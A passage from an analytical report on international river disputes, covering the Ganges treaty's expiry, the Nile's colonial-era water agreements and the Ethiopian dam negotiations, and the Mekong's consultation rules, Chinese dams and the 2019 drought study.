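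While the treaty was in force, India gained little by refusing to agree on changes, because it still had to release at least 90 per cent of Bangladesh's share. In an ordinary period with a flow of 60,000 cusecs at Farakka, that was 27,000 cusecs. This protection applied only "for the period of this Treaty". After expiry, Bangladesh's fallback drops to whatever India chooses to release, which could be 20,000 cusecs. Bangladesh would still have a claim under the law of equitable use and no significant harm, but no agreed amount.

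Delay therefore helps India more as the treaty's expiry approaches. The next sharing season would begin on 1 January 2027, and Bangladesh would need an agreement sooner than India does. If India voluntarily continued the old releases, the effect on farmers would be softer, but Bangladesh would not regain its bargaining position, because India could reduce the releases whenever talks went badly. Bangladesh would also find it harder to win the kind of sympathy abroad that it won in 1976, because there would be no sudden loss of water.

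In theory, an end date can also weaken compliance in earlier years. In the two-state example, the upstream state gains 12.5 at once by cheating. If it values next year at 90 per cent of this year, its later losses add up to 112.5 when the arrangement has no end. With only one more year to run, they are 11.25, so it gains by cheating. A downstream state that foresees this will stop paying sooner, and the arrangement may collapse. There is no sign of this on the Ganges. The frequent failures of 2008 to 2011 came near the middle of the term, although the studies of deliveries only cover the years up to 2017. India may have expected to renew the treaty, and it had other dealings with Bangladesh to protect.

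Those other dealings are Bangladesh's main source of leverage. India still wants transit to its northeast, trade, and cooperation on border security, and it could lose some of these in a dispute over water. But the Lowy Institute notes that much of this cooperation has been restricted or has slowed since 2024, which leaves Bangladesh with less to withhold.

Bangladesh is also trying to improve its fallback. In May 2026 the government approved the Padma Barrage, a $2.8 billion project on its own stretch of the river meant to ease shortages and generate 113 megawatts of electricity. If the barrage can store water from the wetter months for the dry season, India's releases in March and April will matter less, much as the Mangla and Tarbela dams reduced Pakistan's exposure to short interruptions. The barrage would still depend on the water that reaches Bangladesh, and it cannot be ready for the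 2027 dry season.

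## The Nile, where the downstream state was the stronger

On the Indus and the Ganges, India is both the upstream state and the stronger one. On the Nile, the stronger state was Egypt, which is the furthest downstream of the basin's eleven states. For most of the twentieth century, Egypt had the strongest army, the best access to foreign money and by far the largest share of the water.

The White Nile flows from the lakes of equatorial Africa and the Blue Nile from the Ethiopian highlands. They meet at Khartoum and flow north to Egypt, so Sudan is downstream of Ethiopia and upstream of Egypt. Rivers that rise in Ethiopia supply about 85 per cent of the water that reaches Egypt, and the Blue Nile alone carries about 49 billion cubic metres in an average year. Egypt depends on the Nile for 97 per cent of its water needs and Sudan for 55 per cent, according to Egypt Independent's *Washington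 ready to resume meditating GERD dispute* (2026).

### The agreements of 1929 and 1959

In 1929, Britain governed Sudan and much of East Africa. In an exchange of notes with Egypt, it promised that nobody in those territories would build irrigation or power works that harmed Egypt's water supply unless Egypt agreed. This gave Egypt the kind of veto that the Lake Lanoux tribunal later refused to Spain, which was also a downstream state. After independence, Tanganyika (now part of Tanzania) declared that a promise made by its colonial ruler did not bind it, and other upstream states took similar positions.

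Sudan became independent in 1956 and wanted more water. Egypt wanted to build the Aswan High Dam, whose reservoir would flood Sudanese land and the town of Wadi Halfa, so it needed Sudan's consent. In November 1959 the two countries divided the river's whole average flow, which they put at 84 billion cubic metres (bcm) a year. They subtracted 10 bcm for evaporation and seepage and shared the other 74 bcm as follows.

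| State | Existing use (bcm a year) | Gain from the High Dam | Share from 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 48 | 7.5 | 55.5 |
| Sudan | 4 | 14.5 | 18.5 |
| Ethiopia | none counted | none | none |

Egypt also paid Sudan 15 million Egyptian pounds for the flooding. Sudan's share of the water more than quadrupled because it was upstream of Egypt and owned land that Egypt needed. Ethiopia, where most of the water comes from, took no part in the talks.

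Egypt and Sudan promised to take a common position if another country claimed water, and to share any reduction equally. If they conceded 10 bcm to Ethiopia, each would lose 5 bcm, which is 9 per cent of Egypt's share and 27 per cent of Sudan's. The clause therefore gave Sudan a strong reason to help Egypt resist Ethiopian claims.

Ethiopia never joined this treaty and has always rejected it, so Egypt's better legal argument is its long prior use of the water. Ethiopia cites the principle of equitable use in response, and adds that Egypt built the Aswan High Dam without Ethiopia's consent.

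### How Egypt kept its advantage

Ethiopia could do little about the 1959 division for half a century. American engineers surveyed the Blue Nile for the Ethiopian government between 1956 and 1964 and identified dam sites, including one near the present dam. But Ethiopia was poor and fought a long civil war that ended in 1991. It could not pay for a large dam itself, and Egypt had influence with the institutions that might have lent it the money.

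Under the World Bank's notification policy, the other states on the river receive details of the project and normally have up to six months to reply. If one objects, the Bank may ask independent experts for an opinion before deciding whether to go ahead. The policy gives no state a veto, but a lender has little to gain from financing a dam that an important member government calls a threat to its survival. Egypt reportedly used its influence in 1990 to hold up an African Development Bank loan to Ethiopia.

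Egypt could also threaten force. After making peace with Israel in 1979, President Anwar Sadat said that only water could take Egypt to war again. The threat was never easy to carry out, because the Blue Nile gorge is more than a thousand kilometres from Egypt. But it added to the risks for foreign lenders and contractors.

In 2006, Mark Zeitoun and Jeroen Warner named this kind of dominance "hydro-hegemony" in an article in *Water Policy*. They argued that control of a shared river depends on a state's position along it, its power, and its ability to exploit the water with dams and canals. A state with enough power can make up for a poor position. Power here includes military and economic strength, as well as the ability to decide which questions are open for negotiation and to persuade others that the existing division of water is natural. A dominant state rarely has to fight, so the absence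 of war does not show that its neighbours are content. Their main cases included Egypt on the Nile, Israel on the Jordan, and Turkey, an upstream state, on the Tigris and Euphrates.

The political scientist Jan Selby objected that the theory treats states as single actors and separates water from the wider economy, where much of their power comes from. The theory is also hard to test, because its proponents can attribute a downstream state's success to its power and an upstream state's success to a shift in power. Ana Elisa Cascão partly addressed this problem in 2008 by describing how Ethiopia was already challenging Egypt through diplomacy and new sources of finance, three years before Ethiopia announced its dam.

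The theory does improve on the two-state example in one way, by helping to explain the upstream state's fallback, which was simply given as 50 in the example. Egypt helped to keep Ethiopia's fallback low, though nobody can say exactly how much, since war and poverty would have delayed a large dam anyway.

### The upstream states write their own agreement

In 1999 the Nile states, including Egypt, set up a joint body called the Nile Basin Initiative and began to negotiate a treaty for the whole basin. The resulting Cooperative Framework Agreement adopts equitable use and the duty to prevent significant harm, and provides for a permanent commission. It does not allocate volumes of water.

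The negotiators failed to agree on one clause. Most upstream states would accept a duty not to "significantly affect the water security" of another basin state. Egypt and Sudan wanted the clause to protect their current uses and rights as well, which would have written the 1959 shares into a treaty that included Ethiopia. The upstream states opened the agreement for signature in 2010 without that wording, and Egypt and Sudan did not join.

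South Sudan's ratification in 2024 was the sixth, and the agreement entered into force that October. It does not bind Egypt or Sudan, so it took no water from them. But it gave upstream states a common legal text that does not mention the 1959 shares. In Egypt Independent's *Egypt reveals what happened behind closed doors with GERD negotiations* (2026), Egypt's water minister, Hani Sewilam, says that all the basin states except one have agreed to reopen the agreement. Egypt has tried to win over the other states individually. In September 2026, it accepted South Sudan's planned Fula dam after reviewing the technical studies. This supports its claim that it opposes unilateral projects, not upstream development itself.

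### A dam without foreign lenders

Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile, near the Sudanese border, in April 2011, seven weeks after Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, fell from power. The dam can generate about 5,150 megawatts. Its reservoir holds about 74 billion cubic meters, by coincidence the same amount that Egypt and Sudan divided in 1959. Cost estimates range from $4 billion to $5 billion.

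The prime minister, Meles Zenawi, argued at the launch that Sudan and Egypt would benefit too, and that it would be fair for Sudan to pay 30 per cent of the cost and Egypt 20, though he did not expect them to pay. Dombrowsky describes this kind of proposal, in which a downstream state contributes to a dam that also helps it. Egypt thought the dam would harm it and had no interest in contributing.

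Ethiopia therefore raised most of the money at home by selling bonds to citizens, collecting contributions from public employees and borrowing from state banks, although Chinese loans helped pay for transmission lines. President Donald Trump has said that the United States paid for most of the construction, but African Business' *Trump wades back into Egypt-Ethiopia dam dispute* (2026) calls this claim unexplained.

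Ethiopia paid for the dam itself, which was expensive for a poor country, and construction took 14 years. But financing it domestically meant that no lender required Ethiopia to notify Egypt, commission more studies or wait. It also made the dam a national cause. Millions of Ethiopians had given money for the dam and felt that they owned it, so a government that accepted foreign limits on its use would have had to explain that decision to them.

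### What the three states want

Once the reservoir is full, Ethiopia has to release water to earn money from it, so in an ordinary year its interest in electricity is fairly compatible with Egypt's interest in water. The two interests conflict while the reservoir is filling and during droughts.

Ethiopia wanted to fill the reservoir quickly so that the dam would start to pay for itself. Egypt wanted the filling to take longer and to slow down in dry years. Holding back 74 bcm over five years takes an average of almost 15 bcm a year, or about 30 per cent of the Blue Nile's flow. Over ten years, it takes half as much each year.

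Drawing down a reservoir during a drought reduces the electricity the dam generates from each cubic metre, because the water falls a shorter distance. Suppose only 33 bcm flows into the reservoir in each of four dry years, and Ethiopia has promised to release 39 bcm a year. It has to draw 6 bcm a year from storage, or 24 bcm in all, which is about a third of what the reservoir holds. Ethiopia would then need several good years to refill the reservoir, and Egypt would want rules for that period too.

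Ethiopia objects that without the dam Egypt would have received only 33 bcm in each of those years, so the promise would give Egypt more than the natural flow. Egypt can reply that the stored water came from earlier wet years, when it would have flowed into the reservoir behind the Aswan High Dam and been available to Egyptian farmers in the drought. Both points are correct. Which matters more depends on whether the natural flow is measured over a single year or a full cycle of wet and dry years.

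Egypt wants a binding treaty, with outside settlement of disputes. Ethiopia prefers guidelines that it can adjust, and it fears that a fixed release would become an allocation. If it had to let 39 billion of the Blue Nile's average 49 billion cubic metres through every year, it could never use more than about 10 billion upstream for irrigation. An agreement about running one dam would then have much the same effect as the 1959 treaty, which Ethiopia refuses to recognise.

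Sudan has the most mixed interests. A steadier river would let its farmers irrigate for more of the year, reduce seasonal floods and help its hydroelectric plants, and Sudan could import cheap Ethiopian electricity. But its Roseires dam is a short distance downstream and has a much smaller reservoir, so a sudden change in Ethiopia's releases can leave it short of water or overwhelm it within days. When Ethiopia began filling its new reservoir in July 2020, Sudan's irrigation ministry reported that the flow at the border had dropped by 90 million cubic metres a day. Sudan therefore needs daily data and advance warning more than a guaranteed annual volume.

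Egypt has little water to spare. Its population has grown to well over 100 million, agriculture takes about 80 per cent of its water, and it has no other river. Ethiopia has more than 130 million people, and roughly half of them had no electricity while the dam was under construction. Egypt's strongest argument is that an unregulated upstream decision could do serious harm in a drought, while Ethiopia's is that the 1959 shares leave it nothing.

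### How much water could Egypt lose?

Studies of Ethiopia's dam reach very different conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about Egypt's Aswan High Dam. Its reservoir, Lake Nasser, can hold about 162 bcm, nearly three years of Egypt's 1959 share, though Egypt cannot use the water at the bottom. If Lake Nasser starts full, Egypt can draw on it while Ethiopia fills its own reservoir.

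The most alarming estimate came from Essam Heggy and colleagues in *Environmental Research Letters* in 2021. They put Egypt's annual shortage during the filling at about 31 bcm, more than a third of the country's water budget. If Egypt did nothing, they calculated, the cultivated area could shrink by as much as 72 per cent. Their figure for the shortage includes the existing gap between Egypt's supply and its needs, and a large loss of water through seepage into the rock around the new reservoir. In a published reply, Kevin Wheeler, a water engineer, and several colleagues disputed the seepage estimate and criticised the neglect of storage at Aswan.

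The size of the reservoir also shows that the filling alone cannot account for the estimated shortage of 31 bcm. Ethiopia filled the reservoir over five rainy seasons, from 2020 to 2024, at an average of just under 15 bcm a season. Even if all this water had come out of Egypt's supply in the same year, the filling would explain less than half of that estimate.

In a 2020 *Nature Communications* paper, Wheeler and other colleagues simulated the two dams together during the filling, the ordinary years that would follow and a severe drought lasting several years. During the filling, Lake Nasser could fall to levels not seen for decades, but the risk of a shortage in Egypt was fairly low. In ordinary years, Ethiopia and Sudan would gain without much effect on Egyptian users. A long drought could do real harm unless the countries coordinated their reservoirs.

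Events so far fit these results better than the estimate by Heggy and colleagues. The reservoir is full, and Egyptian farming has not collapsed. This is only a partial test, because rains were good in several of the filling years, and Egypt also reused more drainage water and restricted water-intensive crops such as rice. The two dams have not yet operated together through a long drought.

Another simulation, by Mohammed Basheer and colleagues in *Nature Communications* in 2021, linked a model of the river to a model of Egypt's economy. It compared rules resembling a draft agreement from talks in Washington with a more flexible plan, under which Ethiopia would release extra water when Egypt was short and store more when the river was high. The flexible plan could help Egypt in dry periods and also raise Ethiopia's power output. The two countries therefore have joint gains to divide, as in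 the two-state example, but to get them, each government must trust the other's data and rely on help that may be needed only once in a generation.

### Mediation from 2015 to 2023

The leaders of Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan signed a Declaration of Principles in Khartoum in March 2015. They accepted equitable use and the duty to avoid significant harm, and committed to agree on rules for filling and operating the dam. By signing, Egypt in effect accepted that the dam would exist. The three states were to work out the rules in parallel with construction. Ethiopia took this to mean that it could keep building and begin filling while talks continued, and Egypt took it to mean that filling had to wait for an agreement. The declaration left disputes to negotiation, or to mediation if all three consented, so no body could decide which reading was right.

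Before the next major round of talks, International Crisis Group's *Bridging the Gap* (2019) recommended agreeing first on the terms for filling the dam and later on a wider framework for sharing the river. This order would have let the negotiators settle the most urgent question without resolving the larger dispute over rights. They could not separate the two, because rules for drought affect how much water Ethiopia can ever use.

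The United States hosted talks from November 2019, led by its treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, with the World Bank taking part. By February 2020 the Americans had drafted an agreement that set out special releases for a year in which less than 37 bcm flowed down the Blue Nile, and for longer periods in which releases averaged less than 39 bcm over four years or 40 bcm over five. Egypt initialled the draft. Ethiopia declined to sign, arguing that in a prolonged drought it would have to drain its reservoir to unacceptably low levels, as International Crisis Group (2020) reported.

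Sewilam says all three countries had approved the draft and Ethiopia then evaded signing it. Ethiopia says it never accepted the terms and that the Americans had gone from observing the talks to writing them. Neither Sudan nor Ethiopia initialed the draft, which makes the Egyptian claim that all three had approved it doubtful, though the negotiators had agreed on much of the text.

Washington then put pressure on Ethiopia alone. It said Ethiopia should not fill the reservoir without an agreement, and later in 2020 it suspended some aid to Ethiopia. In October, Trump said of the Egyptians, "They'll blow up that dam," and Ethiopia summoned the US ambassador. On the Indus, the World Bank could press Pakistan because it was also offering to pay for Pakistan's canals and dams. The Americans had no comparable offer for Ethiopia, which had already raised the money for its dam.

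The African Union took over the talks in June 2020, led first by South Africa and then by the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Ethiopia preferred this forum and refused when Egypt and Sudan wanted the United Nations, the European Union and the United States to join as mediators. Talks in Kinshasa failed in April 2021. Egypt took the matter to the UN Security Council, which sent the three states back to the African Union that September. A last round of direct talks, from August to December 2023, also ended without agreement.

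Meanwhile, Ethiopia kept filling the reservoir each summer. Each time, it gained more of what it wanted from an agreement without signing one. Egypt's threat of force also became less credible, because an attack on the dam when the reservoir was nearly full would send a huge flood into Sudan, Egypt's closest partner in the dispute.

### Since the dam opened

Ethiopia inaugurated the dam in September 2025, and floods hit parts of Sudan a few weeks later. Egypt blamed Ethiopia for opening the gates without coordination, and Egypt Independent says Ethiopia then cut its releases to 300 million cubic metres a day to avert disaster. Ethiopia's government rejected the accusation and said the dam had reduced the flooding. Both claims can be partly true, since a reservoir can hold back a flood's peak in August and still send too much water down in October because it has no room left. Without shared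 data, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the damage the dam's operators could have prevented.

On 16 January 2026, Trump wrote to Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, offering to restart US mediation. The letter, quoted in TerraDaily's *Trump offers Egypt to mediate on Ethiopia dam* (2026), proposed that Egypt and Sudan receive predictable water releases and that Ethiopia sell or give them electricity. Ahram Online's *Renewed hopes for agreement on the GERD* adds that these releases would cover droughts and prolonged droughts, the issue on which the 2020 draft had failed.

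Egypt and Sudan welcomed the offer. Sudan wanted assurance that refilling the reservoir would not disrupt its own dams, according to Africanews' *Egypt and Sudan welcome US offer to resume mediation* (2026). Ethiopia did not reply publicly. The letter also said that no state should "unilaterally control" the Nile, which is how Egypt describes the problem. *US Offer to Mediate Nile Waters Dispute* (Shinn, 2026) summarises International Crisis Group's assessment that the offer reflected Egypt's main concerns and gave few details of how Washington could broker a settlement. An Ethiopian commentary, allAfrica's *When Mediation Becomes Intimidation*, calls the American role partiality presented as neutral mediation.

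The proposed exchange also offered Ethiopia little that it lacked. Ethiopia already sells electricity to Kenya and Djibouti, sends some through Kenya's grid to Tanzania, and has held early talks about exports to Saudi Arabia. A guaranteed Egyptian purchase at a good price could be worth something, but Ethiopia does not need to accept drought rules to find customers. To persuade Ethiopia, a broker would probably have to compensate it for the power it would lose by draining the reservoir for Egypt. Egypt would find that hard to accept, because paying for drought releases would imply that the stored water belonged to Ethiopia.

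The United States kept trying to broker an agreement. Trump told el-Sisi at the G7 summit in June that he was helping "with a little dam project", according to *Trump Raises Nile Dam Dispute in Egypt Talks* (2026). In August his adviser Massad Boulos offered technical support to all three countries and said that Ethiopia's foreign minister had discussed the dispute in Washington in May. By October the United States was again proposing mediation, according to Africa Intelligence's *Trump envoy offers new mediation on Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam* (2026). The offers had not produced an agreement by early December.

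Ethiopia plans to build three more dams upstream of the existing one, according to *Ethiopia's New Blue Nile Dams Rattle Egypt* (Ncube, 2026). An unnamed Egyptian source responded to similar plans in August by saying that Egypt had "multiple and wide-ranging tools" to defend its interests (allAfrica, *U.S. Signals Readiness to Resume GERD Mediation As Nile Dispute Persists*, 2026). Filling the new reservoirs would also repeat the quarrel of 2020. But if Ethiopia ran them together with the present dam, it could draw on more storage to help Egypt in a drought.

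Egypt and Sudan hardened their joint position on 2 November. In a statement reported in allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights* (2026), they called their water security "indivisible", demanded a binding agreement and insisted that the dispute concerned only themselves and Ethiopia. Limiting the dispute to three states leaves Ethiopia outnumbered and excludes the upstream countries that joined the Cooperative Framework Agreement. Sudan may be siding with Egypt as much because of its civil war as because of the river. Egypt supports the Sudanese army, which controls the government that signed the statement, but Sudan still has an interest in cheap power and steadier irrigation.

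El-Sisi said on 25 October that anyone who expected Egypt to accept a fait accompli was making "a losing wager", while Ethiopia called for "hydro-diplomacy" and better sharing of information, as allAfrica's *Ethiopia Calls for Hydro-Diplomacy On Shared Rivers* (2026) reported. Their public positions overlap only on data-sharing. Sharing data would help Sudan immediately and would not require anyone to settle the 1959 shares.

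### Ports for water

Ethiopia has had no coastline since Eritrea became independent in 1993, and most of its trade passes through Djibouti. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, calls the country a "geographic prisoner". Ethiopia controls water that Egypt needs, and Egypt's friends could provide the sea route that Ethiopia lacks, which looks like a good basis for issue linkage.

In February 2026, *Egypt open to supporting Ethiopia's Red Sea access* (Hendawi, 2026) quoted unnamed sources in Cairo who said Egypt would help Ethiopia get commercial access to the Red Sea if Ethiopia showed flexibility on the Nile and gave up any plan for a military presence on the Red Sea. The sources said the offer carried an implicit threat. Egypt was helping to develop ports in Djibouti and Eritrea, and it could use its regional influence to obstruct Ethiopia's access if Ethiopia refused. An Egyptian official called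 the report "entirely unfounded", according to *Egypt denies report it offered Ethiopia Red Sea access over GERD* (The New Arab, 2026).

A second story appeared in late November, when Egypt's foreign minister, Badr Abdelatty, told journalists in Cairo about a failed Somali initiative. According to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk, Somalia had tried to mediate over the dam and offered Ethiopia commercial use of a port south of Mogadishu, on the Indian Ocean, but Ethiopia refused. allAfrica's *Egypt Reveals Somalia's Failed Mediation Effort in Dispute With Ethiopia* (2026) carried this account on 30 November, along with Egypt's view that the dam and access to the sea are separate matters.

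On the same day, an Egyptian official said reports of a link were "completely unfounded". According to allAfrica's *Egypt Denies Involvement in Talks On Ethiopia's Commercial Port Access* (2026), the official said Abdelatty was referring to an offer Somalia made in talks with Ethiopia in Ankara in December 2024. Turkey convened those talks because Ethiopia had signed a preliminary deal for coastal access with Somaliland, a breakaway region that Somalia claims. Somalia repeated its offer several times, most recently in October 2026, and Egypt says it took no part.

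If the correction is accurate, Somalia was offering a port to end its quarrel with Ethiopia, and nobody had proposed trading the port for water. The known purpose of the Ankara talks supports the correction. But Egypt also had a motive to issue it, since the first version suggested that Egypt might trade away its water rights. Ethiopia had not responded publicly by 1 December, so the only detailed accounts of the supposed trade come from Egyptian officials, unnamed sources and the press in Cairo.

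Egypt has good reasons to keep port access and Nile water separate. Trading a port for drought releases would concede as much to Ethiopia as paying cash for them. It would also weaken Egypt's argument that only states with a Red Sea coast should have a permanent presence there. In August 2026 Egypt rejected any arrangement that gave Ethiopia a port facility or military base, according to WardheerNews' *Egypt Rejects Ethiopia’s Maritime Ambitions, Highlighting Somalia’s Diplomatic Vulnerability* (2026). But Egypt's port agreements and military ties around Ethiopia put pressure on Ethiopia whether or not Egypt mentions the Nile, so the two issues can affect each other even if they are never negotiated together.

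Ethiopia, too, has reasons to refuse a trade. It already has commercial access through Djibouti, so another commercial port would mainly reduce its dependence on one neighbour. It has sought access under its own control, which Somalia did not offer. The exchange would also be hard to enforce. Ethiopia would limit its use of a dam for decades in return for a port that Somalia, or another host under Egyptian influence, could close in a day. Somalia would have to honour a bargain that mainly benefited Egypt, and Egypt could not guarantee that a later Somali government would do so.

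## The Mekong and China's place upstream

China is the strongest state on the Mekong and the furthest upstream, whereas the strongest state on the Nile was the furthest downstream. China has signed no treaty to share the Mekong's water. The river rises on the Tibetan plateau and runs through China, where it is called the Lancang, then through or along Myanmar, Laos, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam to the South China Sea. China has both the position and the power that a state needs to control a river, according to Zeitoun and Warner's theory of hydro-hegemony.

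Only about 16 per cent of the Mekong's water comes from China, but the share is far larger near the border. At Chiang Saen in northern Thailand, it can reach 70 per cent in the dry season, according to Dialogue Earth. The lower states have more at stake. *The role of issue linkage in managing the Mekong* (Pham Do, 2014) puts the annual value of the river's use in 2010 at about $2.4 billion for China and $13.8 billion for Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam together. Irrigation and fishing made up more than four-fifths of the lower states' total.

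China completed eleven large dams on the main river between the early 1990s and 2019, and a twelfth, Tuoba, began generating in 2024. The first eleven can store about 23 billion cubic metres of usable water, based on figures in *Drought Characteristics of Lancang-Mekong River Basin and the Impacts of Reservoir Regulation* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020). That is about 40 per cent of an average year's flow at Jinghong, the dam nearest the border. Xiaowan and Nuozhadu provide more than nine-tenths of this storage.

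The dams store the summer monsoon's flow and release it in the dry season, when the electricity it generates is worth more. Farmers downstream can use the extra dry-season water, but the loss of the summer flood hurts fisheries, especially in Cambodia, where the swollen Mekong normally pushes water back up a tributary into the Tonle Sap lake. The lake's yearly expansion supports a catch of more than 500,000 tonnes of fish.

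### What the lower states agreed

Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam signed the Mekong Agreement on 5 April 1995 and created the Mekong River Commission to carry it out. The agreement allows China and Myanmar to join, but they have been only "dialogue partners" since 1996. China was also one of three states that voted against the UN Watercourses Convention in 1997.

The Mekong River Commission's *1995 Mekong Agreement and Procedural Rules* adopts equitable use without giving any state a fixed volume. Members must cooperate to keep dry-season flows above an acceptable natural minimum and to let enough water reach the Tonle Sap in the wet season, except in historically severe droughts and floods. The steps a state must take before starting a project depend on the location, the season and whether the water leaves the basin.

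| Where and when | Use within the basin | Diversion to another basin |
|---|---|---|
| Tributaries, all year | Notification | Notification |
| Main river, wet season | Notification | Prior consultation |
| Main river, dry season | Prior consultation | Specific agreement signed by all four states |

A state notifies the others by sending its feasibility study, schedule and data to the Joint Committee, which has one senior official from each member. The others can comment, but notification requires nothing further. Prior consultation requires more technical data and gives the other states six months to assess the project and reply. The committee tries to agree on conditions for the project, and the proposing state may not begin until its neighbours have had a chance to discuss it.

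Under the agreement, prior consultation is neither a right to veto a use nor a right to proceed without regard to others. The East-West Center, a research institute in Hawaii, points out that the committee cannot reject a project because it works by consensus. If the four states disagree, the committee records the objections and the proposing state decides what to do. This is close to what the Lake Lanoux tribunal required of France in 1957. Each state can veto dry-season diversions out of the basin, because those need all four signatures. But if all four agree that there is surplus water, a state can divert the surplus after prior consultation.

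In a 1975 declaration, the lower states had adopted a stricter rule, under which each needed the others' approval for projects on the main river. Thailand wanted to pump water to its dry northeast and refused to accept that rule again in the early 1990s, so the negotiators replaced approval with consultation for most uses.

The agreement's text is stricter about damage. A state that receives "proper and valid evidence" that it is causing substantial damage must stop at once until the parties establish the cause. But no independent body judges the evidence. The Commission's ministerial council decides unanimously, so the accused state can block any decision. If the council can't settle the matter, the governments have to negotiate.

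### The Xayaburi dam

In September 2010, Laos submitted the first project for prior consultation, a 1,285-megawatt dam across the main river at Xayaburi. A Thai company was to build it with loans from Thai banks, and Thailand's state electricity utility would buy about 95 per cent of the power.

When the Joint Committee met in April 2011, Laos considered the consultation finished. The other three countries wanted more time and study, and Vietnam proposed a ten-year halt to all dams on the lower main river. The committee could extend the six-month consultation, but only by consensus, so Laos could block an extension. In December, ministers from the four countries called for further study without settling whether construction had to wait. Laos formally began construction in November 2012, and the dam started commercial operation in October 2019.

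*Notification and Consultation Procedures Under the Mekong Agreement* (2014), a legal study of the case, warns that tensions are likely to grow where states lack an effective legal framework for judging large unilateral projects. Consultation led Laos to redesign the dam but not to abandon it. After neighbouring countries objected, the developer spent roughly $400 million more on fish passages and gates to let sediment through. Thailand could have stopped the project by refusing to buy the electricity, which gave it more leverage as a customer than as a member of the Commission.

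Laos has since put several more dams on the main river through prior consultation, which has stopped none of them. One, the 1,460-megawatt Luang Prabang dam, is due to begin operating in 2030.

Another weakness is that the Commission cannot overrule how a state classifies a project, so a state can avoid consultation through the category it chooses. In August 2023, Cambodia notified the Commission of the Funan Techo canal, which would link the Mekong system to the Gulf of Thailand. It classified the canal as a tributary project, a category that needs no consultation. Vietnam, whose delta lies downstream, asked for more information and a joint study of the effects. Cambodia broke ground a year later and in April 2025 signed a financing deal worth about $1.2 billion with Chinese investors.

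### What China offers instead

China has shared river data in stages. In 2002, it agreed to send the Commission flood-season readings from two stations, one on the main river at Jinghong and one on a tributary. During a drought in 2010, it began to share some dry-season information. In October 2020, it agreed to supply data from both stations all year.

These readings show the lower states how much water is coming but not how China's operators plan to run the dams. *New Evidence* (2020, revised 2021), a study from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that a sudden, unannounced release in December 2013 flooded part of Thailand's Chiang Rai province for ten days. In January 2021, China announced a cut in releases from the Jinghong dam several days after the river had begun to fall.

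China has also released water in emergencies. In March 2016, during a drought that let seawater reach far into Vietnam's delta, it increased the flow from the Jinghong dam. A joint assessment by the Commission and China's water ministry found that this raised water levels downstream by about 0.2 to 1.5 metres. The Stimson Center objects that the dams had held back this water during the previous wet season, when it would also have helped.

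While that release was under way, the leaders of all six countries met in Sanya, China, to launch the Lancang-Mekong Cooperation. This forum covers transport, industry, cross-border trade, farming and poverty as well as water. China offered about $1.5 billion in low-interest loans and up to $10 billion in credit lines, and it later set up a centre in Beijing for cooperation on water. The forum has no rules on minimum flows and no equivalent of prior consultation.

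Supporters of the forum see practical cooperation that the Commission never achieved. China takes part, pays for projects and now supplies information throughout the year. *Chinese dams not to blame for low Mekong water levels*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an expert who says there is no serious water conflict on the river. In 2023, the forum's water centre and the Commission published the first results of a joint study, which recommended sharing more information about reservoirs and dam operations.

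Critics reply that everything China offers is voluntary. China can stop sending data or releasing water without breaking a treaty, and a downstream government that wants Chinese loans has reason not to complain. The Stimson Center reports that China treats data on flows and dam operations as a state secret.

China's water releases help farmers downstream, but the lower states have no agreed right to them, much as Bangladesh would have no agreed right to Ganges water if the 1996 treaty lapsed. The lower states have not persuaded China to accept a binding limit because they can offer little that China wants and cannot get by other means.

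Satellites have reduced China's control over information. According to Water Politics, the United States announced funding for the Mekong Dam Monitor, an online service run by the Stimson Center, after China promised year-round data. The Stimson Center's *Consultative processes lead to more accurate monitoring of the Mekong* (2021) describes how, in May 2021, the monitor detected a cut in flow at Jinghong that would lower the river by 1.3 metres, and gave people downstream about 48 hours to prepare.

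China has followed a similar policy on the Brahmaputra, where India is downstream. The river flows from Tibet through northeastern India to Bangladesh, and no treaty governs how its water is shared. China sent India flood-season data under memoranda first signed in 2002, but India said it received none in 2017, the year Indian and Chinese troops faced each other at Doklam. China blamed repairs to its measuring stations. The latest memorandum lapsed in 2023. In July 2025, China began building a group of hydroelectric plants near the river's great bend. They will cost about $170 billion and should eventually generate about three times as much electricity as the Three Gorges Dam. China says the plants will not harm the countries downstream, and that August it agreed to share data in emergencies. India fears sudden floods and lower dry-season flows, and it plans a large storage dam to absorb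 them. Much of the river's water comes from rain that falls in India, which limits what China could withhold. India also weakened its legal position when it suspended the Indus treaty three months before construction began, since China can now cite India's conduct as an upstream state.

### Did the dams worsen the 2019 drought?

In July 2019, normally the flood season, the lower Mekong fell to record lows. Thailand sent its army to help with the drought, and fishing communities on the Tonle Sap later reported catches 80 to 90 per cent below normal.

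In *Monitoring the Quantity of Water Flowing Through the Upper Mekong Basin* (April 2020), Basist and Williams concluded that China's dams had held back water while the lower basin suffered. The US State Department funded the study, and Basist worked for Eyes on Earth, an American research company. The researchers had no data on how China ran its dams, so they estimated how the river would have flowed without the dams.

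They used satellite measurements of microwaves from the ground, which vary with the amount of liquid water near the surface, to build an index of how wet the upper basin was. They then compared this index with the height of the river at Chiang Saen in the 60 months from 1997 to 2001, when the dams had little effect. The best fit was:

River height in metres = 0.921 + 0.554*W* + 0.954*W*²

Here *W* is the wetness index, averaged over several months because rain and melted snow take time to travel downstream. An index of 1 gives a height of 2.4 metres, and an index of 2 gives 5.8. The height rises faster than the index because saturated soil sheds water that dry soil would absorb. The equation explained 89 per cent of the variation in the river's height, with a typical error of 67 centimetres.

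Basist and Williams then applied the equation to the whole period from 1992 to 2019 and subtracted its predictions from the measured heights. The gap widened after Nuozhadu began operating in 2012. For the 2019 wet season, the equation predicted an above-average natural flow from China, but the gauge showed very little water arriving. Over the 28 years, the shortfalls totalled 126.44 metres of river height.

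That total averages roughly 38 centimetres a month over about 333 months, which is less than the equation's typical error. Random errors would largely cancel out over so many months, but a steady bias in the data would not.

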